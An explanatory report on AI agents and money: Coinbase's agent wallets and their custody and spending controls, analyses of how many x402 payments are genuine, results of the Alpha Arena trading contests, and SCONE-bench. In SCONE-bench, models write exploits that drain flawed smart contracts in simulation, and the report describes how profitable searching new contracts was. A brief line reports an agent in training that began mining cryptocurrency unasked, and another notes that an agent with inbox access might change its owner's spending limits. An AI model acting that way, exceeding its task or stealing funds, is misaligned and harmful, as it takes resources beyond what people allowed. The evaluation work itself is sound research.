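Coinbase's *Wallet Types* compares the two kinds of wallet that developers could choose between when AgentKit came out. In the first, Coinbase and the developer each had a share of the key, both had to take part in every signature, and neither could export the key. In the second, the developer held the whole key. The agents that Coinbase promised in under five minutes probably used the second kind, because the first took about ten minutes to set up. Early AgentKit instructions also covered exporting a wallet, which was impossible with the first kind.

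*Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* (Cohler, Nickerson and Kim, 2025) announced the move to enclaves in May 2025. Developers no longer had to store a key or run software for their share of a key. AgentKit now uses these wallets by default, and Agentic Wallets also keep their keys in enclaves.

| Product | Where the private key is | Who can get a payment signed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentKit, 2024 | With the developer, or split between the developer and Coinbase | The developer, or both parties together |
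| AgentKit, current default | In an enclave run by Coinbase | Anyone with the developer's Wallet Secret and access key |
| Agentic Wallets | In an enclave run by Coinbase | The agent, or anyone who can log in through the user's email |
| Coinbase for Agents | With Coinbase, as for any account on the exchange | Coinbase, which lets the agent trade but not withdraw |
| Wallet MCP | With the person's Coinbase Wallet | The person, who approves each transaction |

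### Whether this is self-custody

Reppel and Nickerson (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, say that the enclaves ensure "true self-custody", but Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet* calls the same product a "managed wallet". Self-custody means that no outside company can move or withhold the funds, and Coinbase's wallets meet only part of that test.

Coinbase has limited its own ability to move users' money, but users still have to trust the company. Its staff cannot log in to the enclave, and Amazon's key service can be set to decrypt wallet keys only for an approved version of the Secure Signer. But Coinbase writes that program and presumably decides which version to approve, so it could approve one that signs payments users haven't authorized.

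The login is another weak point. A developer who loses the Wallet Secret can generate a new one in Coinbase's online portal, which immediately invalidates the old one, according to Coinbase's *Update Wallet Secret*. Control of the wallet therefore depends on an account that Coinbase administers, and an intruder who took over that account could probably issue a new secret too.

Coinbase can withhold the funds. Its *Security* says the company screens every transfer and blocks those to sanctioned addresses. Coinbase could also stop signing transactions.

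AWS says developers can export the private key from Coinbase's enclave wallets. A developer who does this could pay anyone without Coinbase's help and would have full self-custody. But Coinbase enforces the spending rules when its own enclave signs, so the rules don't apply to payments signed with an exported key.

The most important credential for Agentic Wallets is the user's email account. Coinbase's *authenticate-wallet*, a skill written for agents to read, says an agent with access to email can log in by itself. Circle's *Quickstart*, for a rival product with a similar login, warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their inbox. In the MCP version of Coinbase's product, users also set their spending limits in an app they log in to with an emailed code. Coinbase says agents can't change those limits, but an agent that could read the inbox and operate the app might be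 able to.

### Caps, screening and approval

*CDP Wallet Policies* (Starr, Dalal and Jayakumaran, 2025) uses AIXBT's loss of 55 ether to explain why an agent's wallet needs spending rules. A developer can restrict a transaction's amount, its recipient and the smart contracts it calls. In the paper's example, one rule accepts any payment of up to 1 ether, and a second accepts up to 2 ether if the recipient is on an approved list. A payment of 1.5 ether to anyone not on the list satisfies neither rule, so the wallet does not sign it.

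The system checks the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that matches. If the developer later added a rule banning an address to the bottom of the list, payments of up to 1 ether could still go to that address, because the first rule would allow them.

A limit on each transaction also does little to stop a thief who can make many transactions. Under the first rule alone, the intruder who took 55 ether from AIXBT could have taken it in 55 payments, and the enclave could have signed them all in about 11 seconds.

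Session caps limit the total an agent can spend through repeated payments. Coinbase's example limits for Agentic Wallets are $0.05 per payment and $5 per session, which allows 100 payments of the maximum size. The $5 cap is not a daily limit, so if each login starts a new session, an agent that logs in ten times in a day can spend up to $50.

Coinbase also checks transactions for signs of crime, which is called "know your transaction" screening, and blocks those it considers high-risk. This may stop a payment to a known criminal, but it is not designed to catch an agent's mistakes. Lobstar Wilde, for example, sent its tokens to someone who had asked for a tip on X, and nothing suggests that his address would have looked suspicious.

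Wallet MCP requires the user to approve every transaction an AI assistant prepares. According to Coinbase's *Wallet MCP*, when the assistant tries to send or swap tokens, it receives a link to pass on to the user, who opens it to review and approve the transaction in Coinbase Wallet. The assistant can prepare complicated transactions this way, including token purchases through Bankr and Clawnch. Coinbase acknowledges that approving every payment makes the system better suited to larger purchases, so it is a poor fit for an agent that buys data a few cents at a time.

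Coinbase for Agents is less consistent. Its official ChatGPT plugin shows a confirmation card before placing an order, but Coinbase says a custom connection from ChatGPT to the same service does not. In Coinbase's tests, Claude previewed an order and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed it in one turn. Claude's desktop app refused most of the orders that its web version accepted. Whether the assistant asks first therefore depends on the model and app, and may change with the next update.

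### The most an agent could lose in a day

Coinbase for Agents has the clearest daily limit. The customer can set a maximum for each order and another for all orders in a rolling 24-hour period, so an agent can't use up one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. Coinbase's servers enforce both limits, and the agent cannot change them.

Suppose a customer puts $2,000 in a separate portfolio, restricts the agent to trading ordinary cryptocurrency there, and sets limits of $100 per order and $500 per 24 hours. The agent can place five $100 orders in 24 hours. If all five buy a coin that becomes worthless, the customer loses $500. The loss could be slightly higher, because Coinbase values an order before it goes through and leaves out fees. The agent cannot send the coins to a stranger, because none of its tools can withdraw them.

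Payments for data don't count towards the trading limit. The agent can pay approved suppliers up to 5 USDC at a time from the customer's general USDC balance, using x402, a protocol for paying for web requests. If the customer has 1,000 USDC there and no other control applies, 200 payments would use it all. In the worst case, the customer would then lose about $1,500 in a day, three times the trading limit, although the extra $1,000 would go to established data companies rather than to a thief.

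All this depends on the customer setting limits, because Coinbase does not otherwise cap orders. In *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account*, Daodu (2026) concludes that the safeguards leave most of the risk with the user. Coinbase's disclaimer supports this by making users solely responsible for reviewing and authorising what the agent does.

### Keeping the key with the developer

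MetaMask, which makes a popular crypto wallet, also has a kit for agents that lets developers choose who holds the private key. In one mode, MetaMask keeps the key in an enclave. In the other, called "bring your own wallet", MetaMask says the developer supplies a mnemonic, a list of words from which software can derive the key.

The second mode is strict self-custody, because the developer can sign without any company's help. But anyone who copies the words from the developer's computer can take everything, and limits written into the agent's code won't stop them. Reppel told Decrypt, as quoted by Eco, that Coinbase's enclaves are "several orders of magnitude safer than just having a private key on disk". The number is sales talk, but the enclave does protect against a thief who copies files from the server. If those files include the Wallet Secret and access key, the thief can still request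 payments, but the spending rules apply to those requests and the developer can replace the secret.

Developers who prefer to hold the key themselves can also use Coinbase's AgentKit to sign Solana transactions with a private key stored in the settings on their own server.

### Do agents need crypto because banks refuse them?

In arguing for these products, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote on 9 March 2026 that there would soon be more AI agents than humans making transactions. "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet," he added (Kennedy, 2026, *When AI agents start making payments*). FinTech Weekly (2026) explains that he was referring to banks' identity checks, which nobody has to pass to generate a private key. In another post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms’ AI Pivots*, he said that agents also can't wait three days for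 a wire transfer.

Armstrong is right about the identity checks, but an agent can pay from an account whose owner the bank has already identified. Payment firms are building systems for this. MEXC reports that Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, which tracks purchases made by AI, and Google also has its Agent Payments Protocol. Roberts lists Visa and Stripe among the other companies investing in payments by agents. With Coinbase for Agents, the agent likewise trades in a customer's account.

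Lower fees are a better argument for crypto. Roberts points out that credit card fees make very small one-off purchases uneconomic, while a payment on a blockchain like Base can cost less than a cent to process. An agent that buys thousands of small pieces of data would benefit from the lower fees even if its owner had a bank account.

Armstrong's argument applies best to an agent with no identified owner. An agent with its own inbox could follow Coinbase's instructions and log in to an Agentic Wallet with an emailed code, which is much less than a bank would ask for. It would still need somebody to send it money, and Coinbase could still refuse to sign its payments. If it generated its own private key instead, it could avoid Coinbase's checks but would lose the spending limits.

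## x402 payments and how many of them agents make

x402 is a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request in stablecoins without opening an account with the seller. Coinbase launched it in May 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it had carried more than 138 million payments on Base, according to Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain analysis. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, presents them as purchases by AI agents. But researchers who traced the money found that most payments never left a single wallet or a group of linked wallets, and the ledger cannot show how many of the others came from an AI.

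### From request to delivery

The protocol is named after 402, one of the status codes that web servers send with their replies, such as 404 for a missing page. In 1997 the web's engineers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", for a time when paying for online content would be common. Visa says fixed card fees kept such payments from becoming routine. OpenZeppelin (2026) puts the minimum card fee at 30 cents, thirty times the price of a one-cent purchase.

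Suppose an agent needs the text of a web page. Firecrawl, a company that collects such text, sells it for a cent per query, according to Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. An x402 purchase would go like this:

1. The agent's software sends an ordinary web request to the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the token, the blockchain and the seller's address.
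3. The software signs an authorisation to transfer one cent in USDC from the agent's wallet to that address.
4. It repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
5. A service called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the gas. The USDC contract then moves the cent.
6. The server delivers the text.

The exchange takes about a second, according to *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an audit by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data. The signature covers the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator cannot redirect the money. Because the facilitator pays the gas, an agent needs only USDC to buy things.

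Sellers normally open accounts for customers so that they can recognise them and bill them later. With x402, the customer sends payment with the request, so the seller does not need to bill them later or know who they are. Levine, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund, bought the data for his article from an x402 seller for 47 cents, and an agent with no identified owner could make the same purchase.

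Anyone can run a facilitator. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 facilitators on Base, though Coinbase's handled 63.5% of the payments. In July 2026 a foundation for x402 launched under the Linux Foundation, with Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google among its 40 members.

### What the ledger leaves out

A completed payment on Base leaves a record of the amount and the addresses of the payer, recipient and facilitator. The web request and the delivery happen off the blockchain. A payment would therefore leave the same kind of record whether the payer was an AI that decided to buy a weather report, a script that buys one every hour, a developer testing a new server, or someone paying a second wallet of their own and receiving nothing.

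Data companies often label x402 payments "agentic". Dune, for example, puts them in a searchable dataset called *agentic payments*. The label reasonably describes what Coinbase designed the protocol for, but adding up the rows gives a count of x402 payments, whether or not agents made them.

The usual methods of spotting fake trading do not work well here either. Investigators look for automated activity at all hours, identical amounts, and many wallets funded from the same source. Real agents would show all three signs, because they are automated, they pay fixed prices, and a company that manages its customers' wallets may well fund them from one account. Ling and colleagues concluded that the only established test that still works is whether the money reaches somebody outside the payer's control.

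### The boom of late 2025

The first surge in x402 payments came from a memecoin called PING, which people could obtain in October 2025 by making small USDC payments through the protocol. They did not need an agent to do this. When PING launched on 25 October, daily payments on Base rose by about 1.46 million. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* describes much of x402's early growth as speculation of this kind.

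The next surge was larger and had even less to do with commerce. On 13 November three wallets began sending payments to themselves. They made 27.1 million payments in about two weeks and stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November. According to Crowdfund Insider, Chainalysis treats a self-payment as a newcomer's test, and found that the share of testers who went on to pay somebody else had quadrupled in six months. Testing may explain why most wallets pay themselves, but these three wallets made 98% of the self-payments that Ling and colleagues counted.

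The number of wallets making payments on Base fell during the boom, from 175,234 in October to 118,764 in November and 46,791 in December. Over the same months, the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 541 and then to 920.

### Sorting 136.7 million payments

Ling and colleagues counted 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted a transfer as x402 if the USDC contract had recorded a signed authorisation and one of the 30 known facilitators had submitted it.

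They then treated two wallets as belonging together if the same address had funded both and dealt almost entirely with one operator, or if the wallets' addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be a coincidence. Sharing an exchange did not link two wallets, because exchanges and similar services fund wallets for thousands of unrelated people.

Each payment then went into one of three categories. A fictitious payment is one a wallet makes to itself, or one within a linked group that sends nothing to outsiders. An internal payment is one between two members of a linked group that sends some money to outsiders. An unattributed payment goes to someone outside the payer's group, or comes from a payer with no known group.

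| Category | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

The largest group belonged to lnpay, which advertises a payment gateway. One address funded 337 wallets with 40 or 50 USDC each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a central address, or hub, and none to an outside seller. The hub took in $415,765 and sent 98.34% of it back to the funding address, so the payments used up only $6,917 of the group's money.

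A group linked to the company t54 made 29.5 million payments, 0.9% of them to recipients outside the group. Of the group's payers, 70% made their first payment on the same day. In another group, four wallets made almost 8.9 million payments, and money returned to the group's hub 16 seconds after leaving it.

Ling and colleagues reasonably call such payments internal rather than fake, because a platform might hold its customers' wallets, serve real requests and record each one as a payment to itself. They compare these payments to entries in a payment processor's own books, which nobody would count as sales to new merchants. They make no claim about what lnpay or anyone else intended.

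The internal category depends most on how the wallets were grouped, since a shared funder alone does not prove that wallets have the same owner. For the three largest groups, the researchers had further evidence, such as money flowing back to the funder. Even if every group without such evidence consisted of independent customers, the combined fictitious and internal share would still be 72.38%, down from 84.98%.

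### How much of the money was independent

The researchers do not give a single figure for genuine spending. They give a range from $187,861 to $20.3 million.

The upper figure includes all payments that could not be shown to be fictitious, including $7.4 million of internal payments and $12.8 million of unattributed ones. The lower figure counts only the unattributed money that went to a seller listed in the Bazaar, Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services. The other roughly $12.6 million went to addresses outside the catalogue. Some may belong to private services with real customers, and others may be ordinary wallets.

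Even the lower figure could be too high. It excludes payments between wallets with a known link, but a careful seller could fund a "customer" without leaving a visible link. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a link does not prove there is none.

They also tried to judge the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people read summaries of 500 payers' activity and labelled each payer as real demand, manufactured or unclear. The researchers trained three simple statistical models on the 438 clear cases and applied them to all 457,400 unattributed payers. By majority vote, the models classed 87.82% of them as behaving like manufactured traffic. This estimate deserves less weight than the tracing, because real agents can behave much like fake ones and models trained on people's guesses will reproduce any misconceptions those people have about agents.

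Payers in the fictitious and internal categories were active almost evenly around the clock, while most customers of advertised services had a strong daily pattern. The most likely explanation is that people were using software while they were awake. Those customers' purchases are the most credible in the data, and they look like the work of assistants and scripts running with a person present, rather than of agents operating independently.

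### The price of a payment that means nothing

Making millions of payments to oneself costs very little on x402 because the facilitator pays the gas. From a sample of 39 payments, Ling and colleagues found that each used 86,288 units of gas on average, at 0.0098 gwei per unit. The cost in ether of the whole count was therefore

86,288 × 0.0098 gwei × 136,708,672 ≈ 116 ether,

which they value at $355,583, or about a quarter of a cent per payment. The range is wide, from $96,000 to $554,000, because gas prices change from day to day. A larger sample of 612 payments, spread across facilitators and months, gave only $142,996. This lower estimate is probably the better one, because it reflects how cheap gas was in the busiest months. It also agrees with Bitquery, which found that gas consumed about a fifth of a typical payment on Base in August 2026. The median payment there was 0.6 cents, so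 a fifth of it is slightly more than a tenth of a cent.

Operators had reasons to increase the number of payments. The website x402scan ranks services by that number, and promoters of several tokens have cited the protocol's traffic. Operators could also raise their ranking without paying the gas fees themselves.

Coinbase began charging a fee per payment on 1 January 2026, and the daily number of payments on Base fell by roughly 684,000. It averaged 145,500 from January to June, compared with more than two million in November. Some of the large groups were already closing down in January, so the researchers cannot say how much of the fall the fee caused. But customers who needed a service are unlikely to have left in such numbers over so small a fee.

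### TRM's search for agents

Ling and colleagues asked whether payments went to independent sellers. TRM Labs, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools, also tried to estimate how many buyers were agents. In TRM's *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) starts with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. After removing wallets that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, he is left with $25.62 million.

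Hodge then applies two tests to what remains. A payer passes the loose test, and counts as a possible agent, if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the strict test, it must also have paid this way for months, and must either have paid more than one seller or appear in ERC-8004, a public register of agents. Payers that pass the loose test account for 7.5% of the $25.62 million, or about $1.9 million, and those that pass the strict test account for 0.6%, or about $154,000. Hodge estimates agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

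The weakest part of Hodge's test is the requirement that amounts vary. Hodge assumes that an agent tries different services, whereas a script repeats the same purchase. But an agent built to check one database would pay the same price every time, and Hodge concedes that the test would misclassify it as a script. Many agents today could well work this way.

The dollar limit may exclude even more. Payments of $1 or more make up 95% of the value moved through x402 on Base, according to the Chainalysis figures in Crowdfund Insider. An agent that regularly bought $5 reports would fail both of Hodge's tests, so a low share of the value was likely from the start.

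Other errors would make the estimate too high. The screen for sellers with fewer than ten buyers would miss a fleet like lnpay's, in which 337 wallets pay one hub. Varied prices do not show that a model made a choice, since a simple program that buys by the kilobyte pays a different amount each time. Hodge's range is a useful rough guide, but the true share could lie outside it.

TRM has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells compliance monitoring, and Hodge concludes that "agentic commerce will need agentic compliance". But TRM has no obvious commercial reason to report a low count, since a bigger agent economy would need more monitoring.

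### One month of signed payments

Bitquery counted much more broadly, including every USDC payment made with a signed authorisation in August 2026 on five blockchains (Base, Polygon, Arbitrum, Ethereum and Optimism), whoever submitted it. It found 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion. But 88% of the money was accounted for by a single Arbitrum contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains. The signing method x402 relies on is older than x402, and bridges, exchanges and shops use it too.

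Bitquery identified agents mainly by payment size, assuming that people move dollars and agents move a cent or less. By this measure, agents made 71% of the payments. Two loops of repeated payments accounted for 83% of those. On Polygon, a few hundred wallets sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen addresses. On Base, one wallet paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days, for a total of 13.2 million payments.

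Bitquery values agents' payments on the two blockchains at about $57,000 for the month, but it gives the same figure for the Polygon loop alone. At 0.7 cents per payment, the Base wallet would have added roughly $55,000, and the total would still be small.

The Base wallet shows how hard these payments are to interpret. It paid 183,820 different prices, so it passes Hodge's test for varied amounts. Its supplier kept the money, unlike in the loops that Ling and colleagues found, where the money was sent back. The wallet could belong to a real customer who buys a lot of data, or to someone paying themselves. Hodge's screen for large flows from one or two payers would probably remove it, which would be a mistake if the customer is real.

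Excluding the two loops leaves about 2.2 million payments a month, spread over thousands of buyers and sellers. Bitquery calls this the honest size of agent commerce. It is a better estimate than the headline count, but it uses price to identify agents' payments, so it still includes small payments made by scripts.

The company uses its article to promote a tool for querying its database, and "Almost none of it was AI agents" is a headline that attracts readers. But the company publishes the main addresses behind its figures, so others can check them.

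### Why the totals differ

| Source | Period | What it counted | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | Known facilitators on Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | From May 2025 | Known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | x402, without known wash trading and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
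| OpenZeppelin, citing Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | Payments attributed to agents | 176 million | $73 million |
| Grigera Naón, citing Chainalysis | Mid-2025 to the third quarter of 2026 | x402 on Base | Over 138 million | Not given |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | All signed USDC authorisations on five blockchains | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Estimates of the total value of x402 payments depend most on which transactions count as x402. When Ling and colleagues counted every signed authorisation on Base, as Bitquery does, their total rose from $44.1 million to $772.1 million, though the number of payments rose by less than 3%. A few large transfers unrelated to x402 made up most of the increase.

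Researchers who count only known facilitators get similar results. Using a looser rule, Ling and colleagues also found $9 million in 49.5 million payments on Solana. Together with the payments on Base, that comes to about $53 million, very close to TRM's total. But a list of facilitators can go out of date. Bitquery found that 20 wallets funded from a single source submitted nine out of ten payments it counted on Base, and it could not work out who ran the wallets.

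Chainalysis seems to count fewer payments than Ling and colleagues do. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports Chainalysis's total as 138.5 million by the end of September, only 1.8 million more than Ling and colleagues had found by 23 June. Even at the slow pace of early 2026, Base would have added about 14 million payments between those dates. Chainalysis is therefore unlikely to be overstating the number of payments, but treating them as purchases by agents is doubtful.

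Keyrock's $73 million is higher than TRM's figure even though TRM's covers a longer period, so Keyrock's may include other facilitators or payment systems. Visa's figure is much lower because Artemis, the data firm it commissioned, removed payments it recognised as wash trading (trading with oneself to inflate volume) or tests. Artemis still kept 109.6 million payments, which must include many that Ling and colleagues would call internal. Visa makes its money from cards but also supports stablecoin payments, and it concludes that cards and stablecoins will both have a place.

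The payment figures on x402.org, the protocol's own website, are much higher than Ling and colleagues' measurements suggest. Particle News' *coinbases x402 tops 100 million transactions on base* quoted the site in June 2026 as showing 72.41 million payments and $24.24 million in the latest 30 days. At the rate Ling and colleagues measured, Base would have had about 4.4 million payments in that time. Adding every payment they found on Solana since September 2025 would still leave the total below 54 million. In August, Solana Compass' *solana flips base in daily x402 transactions* (2026) repeated a similar monthly figure, 75.41 million. The closest match is the boom of November 2025, when Base alone had 64.3 million payments, so the website may have kept showing an old total.

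This would also explain part of a discrepancy that Levine describes. Bloomberg, citing x402.org, reported $24 million of agent payments in 30 days. The data company Allium found about $3 million for supposedly the same period, and an analyst at Artemis got $1.6 million after removing wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles. Levine's firm invests in crypto companies and would benefit from a larger number, which makes his preference for $1.6 million more persuasive.

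### What sellers earn

An agent can also sell through x402 by running a server that requests payment to the agent's own address. If agents could find enough customers this way, they would not need gifts or a memecoin, but the figures for sellers are discouraging.

In June 2026 Ling and colleagues found 25,163 services for Base in Coinbase's Bazaar. These used only 811 payment addresses, because two companies had created more than three quarters of the listings from templates. The two companies' combined lifetime revenue was about $2,234. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, and the median lifetime revenue among them was $3.96.

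| Lifetime revenue | Catalogued recipients |
|---|---|
| Any payment | 624 |
| At least $1 | 423 |
| At least $10 | 249 |
| At least $50 | 134 |
| At least $100 | 97 |

A single test by the developer would be enough to put an address in the top row. Many sellers had also gone. The researchers sent one request to each of 910 websites in the catalogue, and only 474 replied with a demand for payment.

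Six recipients had each taken in more than $100,000. But the largest earners were mainly the hubs of fictitious and internal groups, which means much of their revenue came from wallets linked to their own.

Bitquery counted 54,383 addresses on Base that received a signed payment in August 2026, whether or not they were in the catalogue. The median address collected $2.50 that month, and two in five got less than a dollar. Of the 80,642 addresses that received a payment in July, fewer than 6% received another in August.

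The busy sellers lasted much longer. About 1,300 took ten or more payments in July, and roughly three quarters were still being paid in August. Among the 95 with at least 1,000 payments, 97% were. Some of these sellers are surely the real, recurring businesses that Bitquery takes them to be, but regular payments are weak evidence of real customers on x402. Ling and colleagues found that payers in the fictitious category were among the most persistent, with a median active life of 220 days.

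### Could an agent live on its sales?

Decentralised.co estimates that a coding agent costs a dollar an hour to run. At that rate, the median seller's $2.50 would pay for two and a half hours a month. To run nonstop, an agent would need 2,400 paid queries a day at Firecrawl's price of a cent per query, or 4,000 at the median price on Base, not counting the cost of answering them.

The market as a whole could support somewhat more agents than this suggests. The $187,861 that demonstrably reached catalogued sellers could have covered the running costs of about 28 such agents for the 280 days, and the upper bound of $20.3 million could have covered about 3,000. The range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even 3,000 is far fewer than the tens of thousands of agents that Virtuals has launched.

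These figures are limited evidence about agents because nobody knows how many of the sellers are agents. The sellers Levine names, such as Firecrawl and the image service Freepik, are companies that also accept cards, and x402 may be a sideline for them. A company or an agent can also use several addresses, which would lower the median. Many of the addresses probably belong to developers who built something quickly and never looked for customers, so we can't use the median to estimate what a capable agent could earn if it tried.

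An agent also does not have to run all day. If it ran only when a customer paid, it could keep its costs below its income, however small, though it would have little left over for anything else. Agents can earn money outside x402 too, as Felix Craft has done by selling information products to people.

The sales figures show that an agent needs more than an address and a price list to attract buyers. Any agent with a wallet, including one of Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, can start charging for requests within minutes, but so can everyone else, and nearly all sellers make almost no sales. New tokens had the same problem. Escrow, as in Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, may make buyers more willing to trust an unfamiliar seller, but it doesn't give them a reason to buy.

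For now, the buyers' money comes mostly from people. Grigera Naón describes the normal arrangement as an allowance, in which a developer puts USDC in the agent's wallet and the agent spends it without asking about each purchase. Chainalysis found that about 90% of the active wallets it followed received another deposit within 30 days. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment also fell, from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Chainalysis takes the drop as a sign that developers are putting agents to work sooner. That may be right, but fleets like lnpay's could also produce these figures, because their wallets receive money from a single source, spend it at once and get more.

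## Tests of whether models can earn money by trading or finding flaws

An agent without donors or customers could still try to make money by trading or by stealing from smart contracts with flawed code. In autumn 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade with, and four of them lost between 42% and 59% of it. Models have done much better at exploiting flawed contracts, though researchers have tested this only in simulation. At Alibaba, an agent in training began mining cryptocurrency without being asked.

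### Alpha Arena

Nof1 ran the first season of its contest, Alpha Arena, from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that models can do well on ordinary tests by memorising the answers during training. A live market avoids this problem because future prices can't be in the training data. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, took the same approach to currency trading.

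The models traded on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, without anyone approving their orders. According to AI World, they all received the same instructions and market data, and could buy, sell, hold or close positions in six major cryptocurrencies. The data was purely numerical, so the models had no news to react to. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder, Jay A. Zhang, announced:

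| Model | Developer | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | Alibaba | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | $4,126 | −59% |

The six models started with a combined $60,000 and ended with $42,298. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, and ForkLog noticed that the contest's website also showed worse figures than Zhang's.

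The losses were so large partly because the models could use leverage. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and let a trader take a position much larger than the account. With ten times leverage, a trader with $10,000 can hold a $100,000 position. If the price moves 6% against that position, the trader loses $6,000.

Leverage also multiplies fees, because the exchange charges them on the whole position. If the fee is 0.05% per trade, opening and closing the $100,000 position costs $100, or 1% of the account. Doing this once a day for 17 days would cost $1,700, which is three quarters of what Qwen made in the contest. A news report, *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain*, contrasts Qwen's disciplined exits with GPT-5's frequent reversals. Each reversal means paying fees to close one position and open another.

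### Skill or luck

Qwen's 22% gain is about what we would expect from the luckiest of six traders with no skill. If each account randomly gained or lost about 5% a day, the typical spread in results after 17 days would be 5% × √17, or about 21%. The best of the six would finish roughly 26% ahead on average, before fees.

A real advantage would take a long time to show up against swings of that size. If a model could make 0.5% a day on average, which would be an enormous edge, its average profit would be twice the statistical error only after

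(2 × 5% / 0.5%)² = 400 days.

The swings in the contest were at least as large as this example assumes. ForkLog reports that DeepSeek was at one point more than $13,000 ahead but finished with a profit of $489. DeepSeek would have looked much better at trading if Nof1 had ended the season on that earlier day.

The models' trading patterns also make the results hard to interpret. Grok and Gemini tended to bet on falling prices, according to AI World, so their results depended heavily on which way the market moved in those two and a half weeks. The organisers acknowledged that short-term returns may reflect chance. They planned a second season with longer tests and several prompts for each model.

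Before that, they ran season 1.5, in which eight models traded US stocks. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, gives its official start date as 20 November 2025. It closed on 3 December. The winner was a "mystery model" that turned out to be Grok 4.20. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*, which relies on a post on X, reports that it finished with about $11,060 and was the only model in profit.

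Shortly after the close, Aigazine reported balances of $5,953 for Qwen3 Max and $5,940 for DeepSeek, the two winners from the first season, so each had lost about 40%. Aigazine is a weak source and stocks differ from crypto, but these figures are no evidence that Qwen's first result came from lasting skill.

In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, magis finds the results of other public experiments so far "indistinguishable from random". As the title suggests, anyone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret, so the public record may be missing real successes. The team behind ai16z, which had promised an AI fund manager, also came to doubt that models could trade well without human insight.

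### Replaying real thefts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, which came from a project between Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. It uses 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the software makes a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen point in the past, so no real money moves. An agent gets the contract's source code, programming tools and up to an hour to write a program that takes money from the contract. The software runs the program on the copy and checks whether the agent gained at least 0.1 ether or BNB (the currency of BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain). The researchers convert the gains to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the original theft.

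Ten models, with eight attempts each, together succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. But they could have read about the real thefts from many of these contracts during training. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, taking up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone succeeded on 13 of the 20 contracts exploited after 1 June 2025, taking $3.7 million.

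Most of that money came from very few contracts. One case accounted for $3.5 million of Opus 4.5's total, and two cases made up 92% of the $4.6 million. Because a model's total could jump as soon as it solved one valuable case, the researchers' best-known finding, that simulated revenue had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, is less informative than it sounds. The success rate, which rose from 2% to 56% in a year, is better evidence of improvement.

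Each agent also started with a million ether or BNB, more than any real agent in these cases had. The results don't show how many of the exploits would have worked with less money.

### Searching new contracts for a profit

A real thief has to find flaws before exploiting them, so a test that uses only contracts with known flaws cannot show whether theft is profitable. On 3 October 2025, Xiao and colleagues therefore ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. They chose tokens that people were trading, with at least $1,000 of liquidity.

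Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. That left a simulated profit of $218, a return of about 6% before the cost of the researchers' time.

A profit this small depends on chance and timing. If other contracts have flaws at the same rate, an agent that spent another $1,738 on searching would find one flaw on average, but about 37% of the time it would find none. One of the two flaws could have yielded nearly $19,000 when the token's liquidity peaked in June, which would have raised the profit to more than $16,000.

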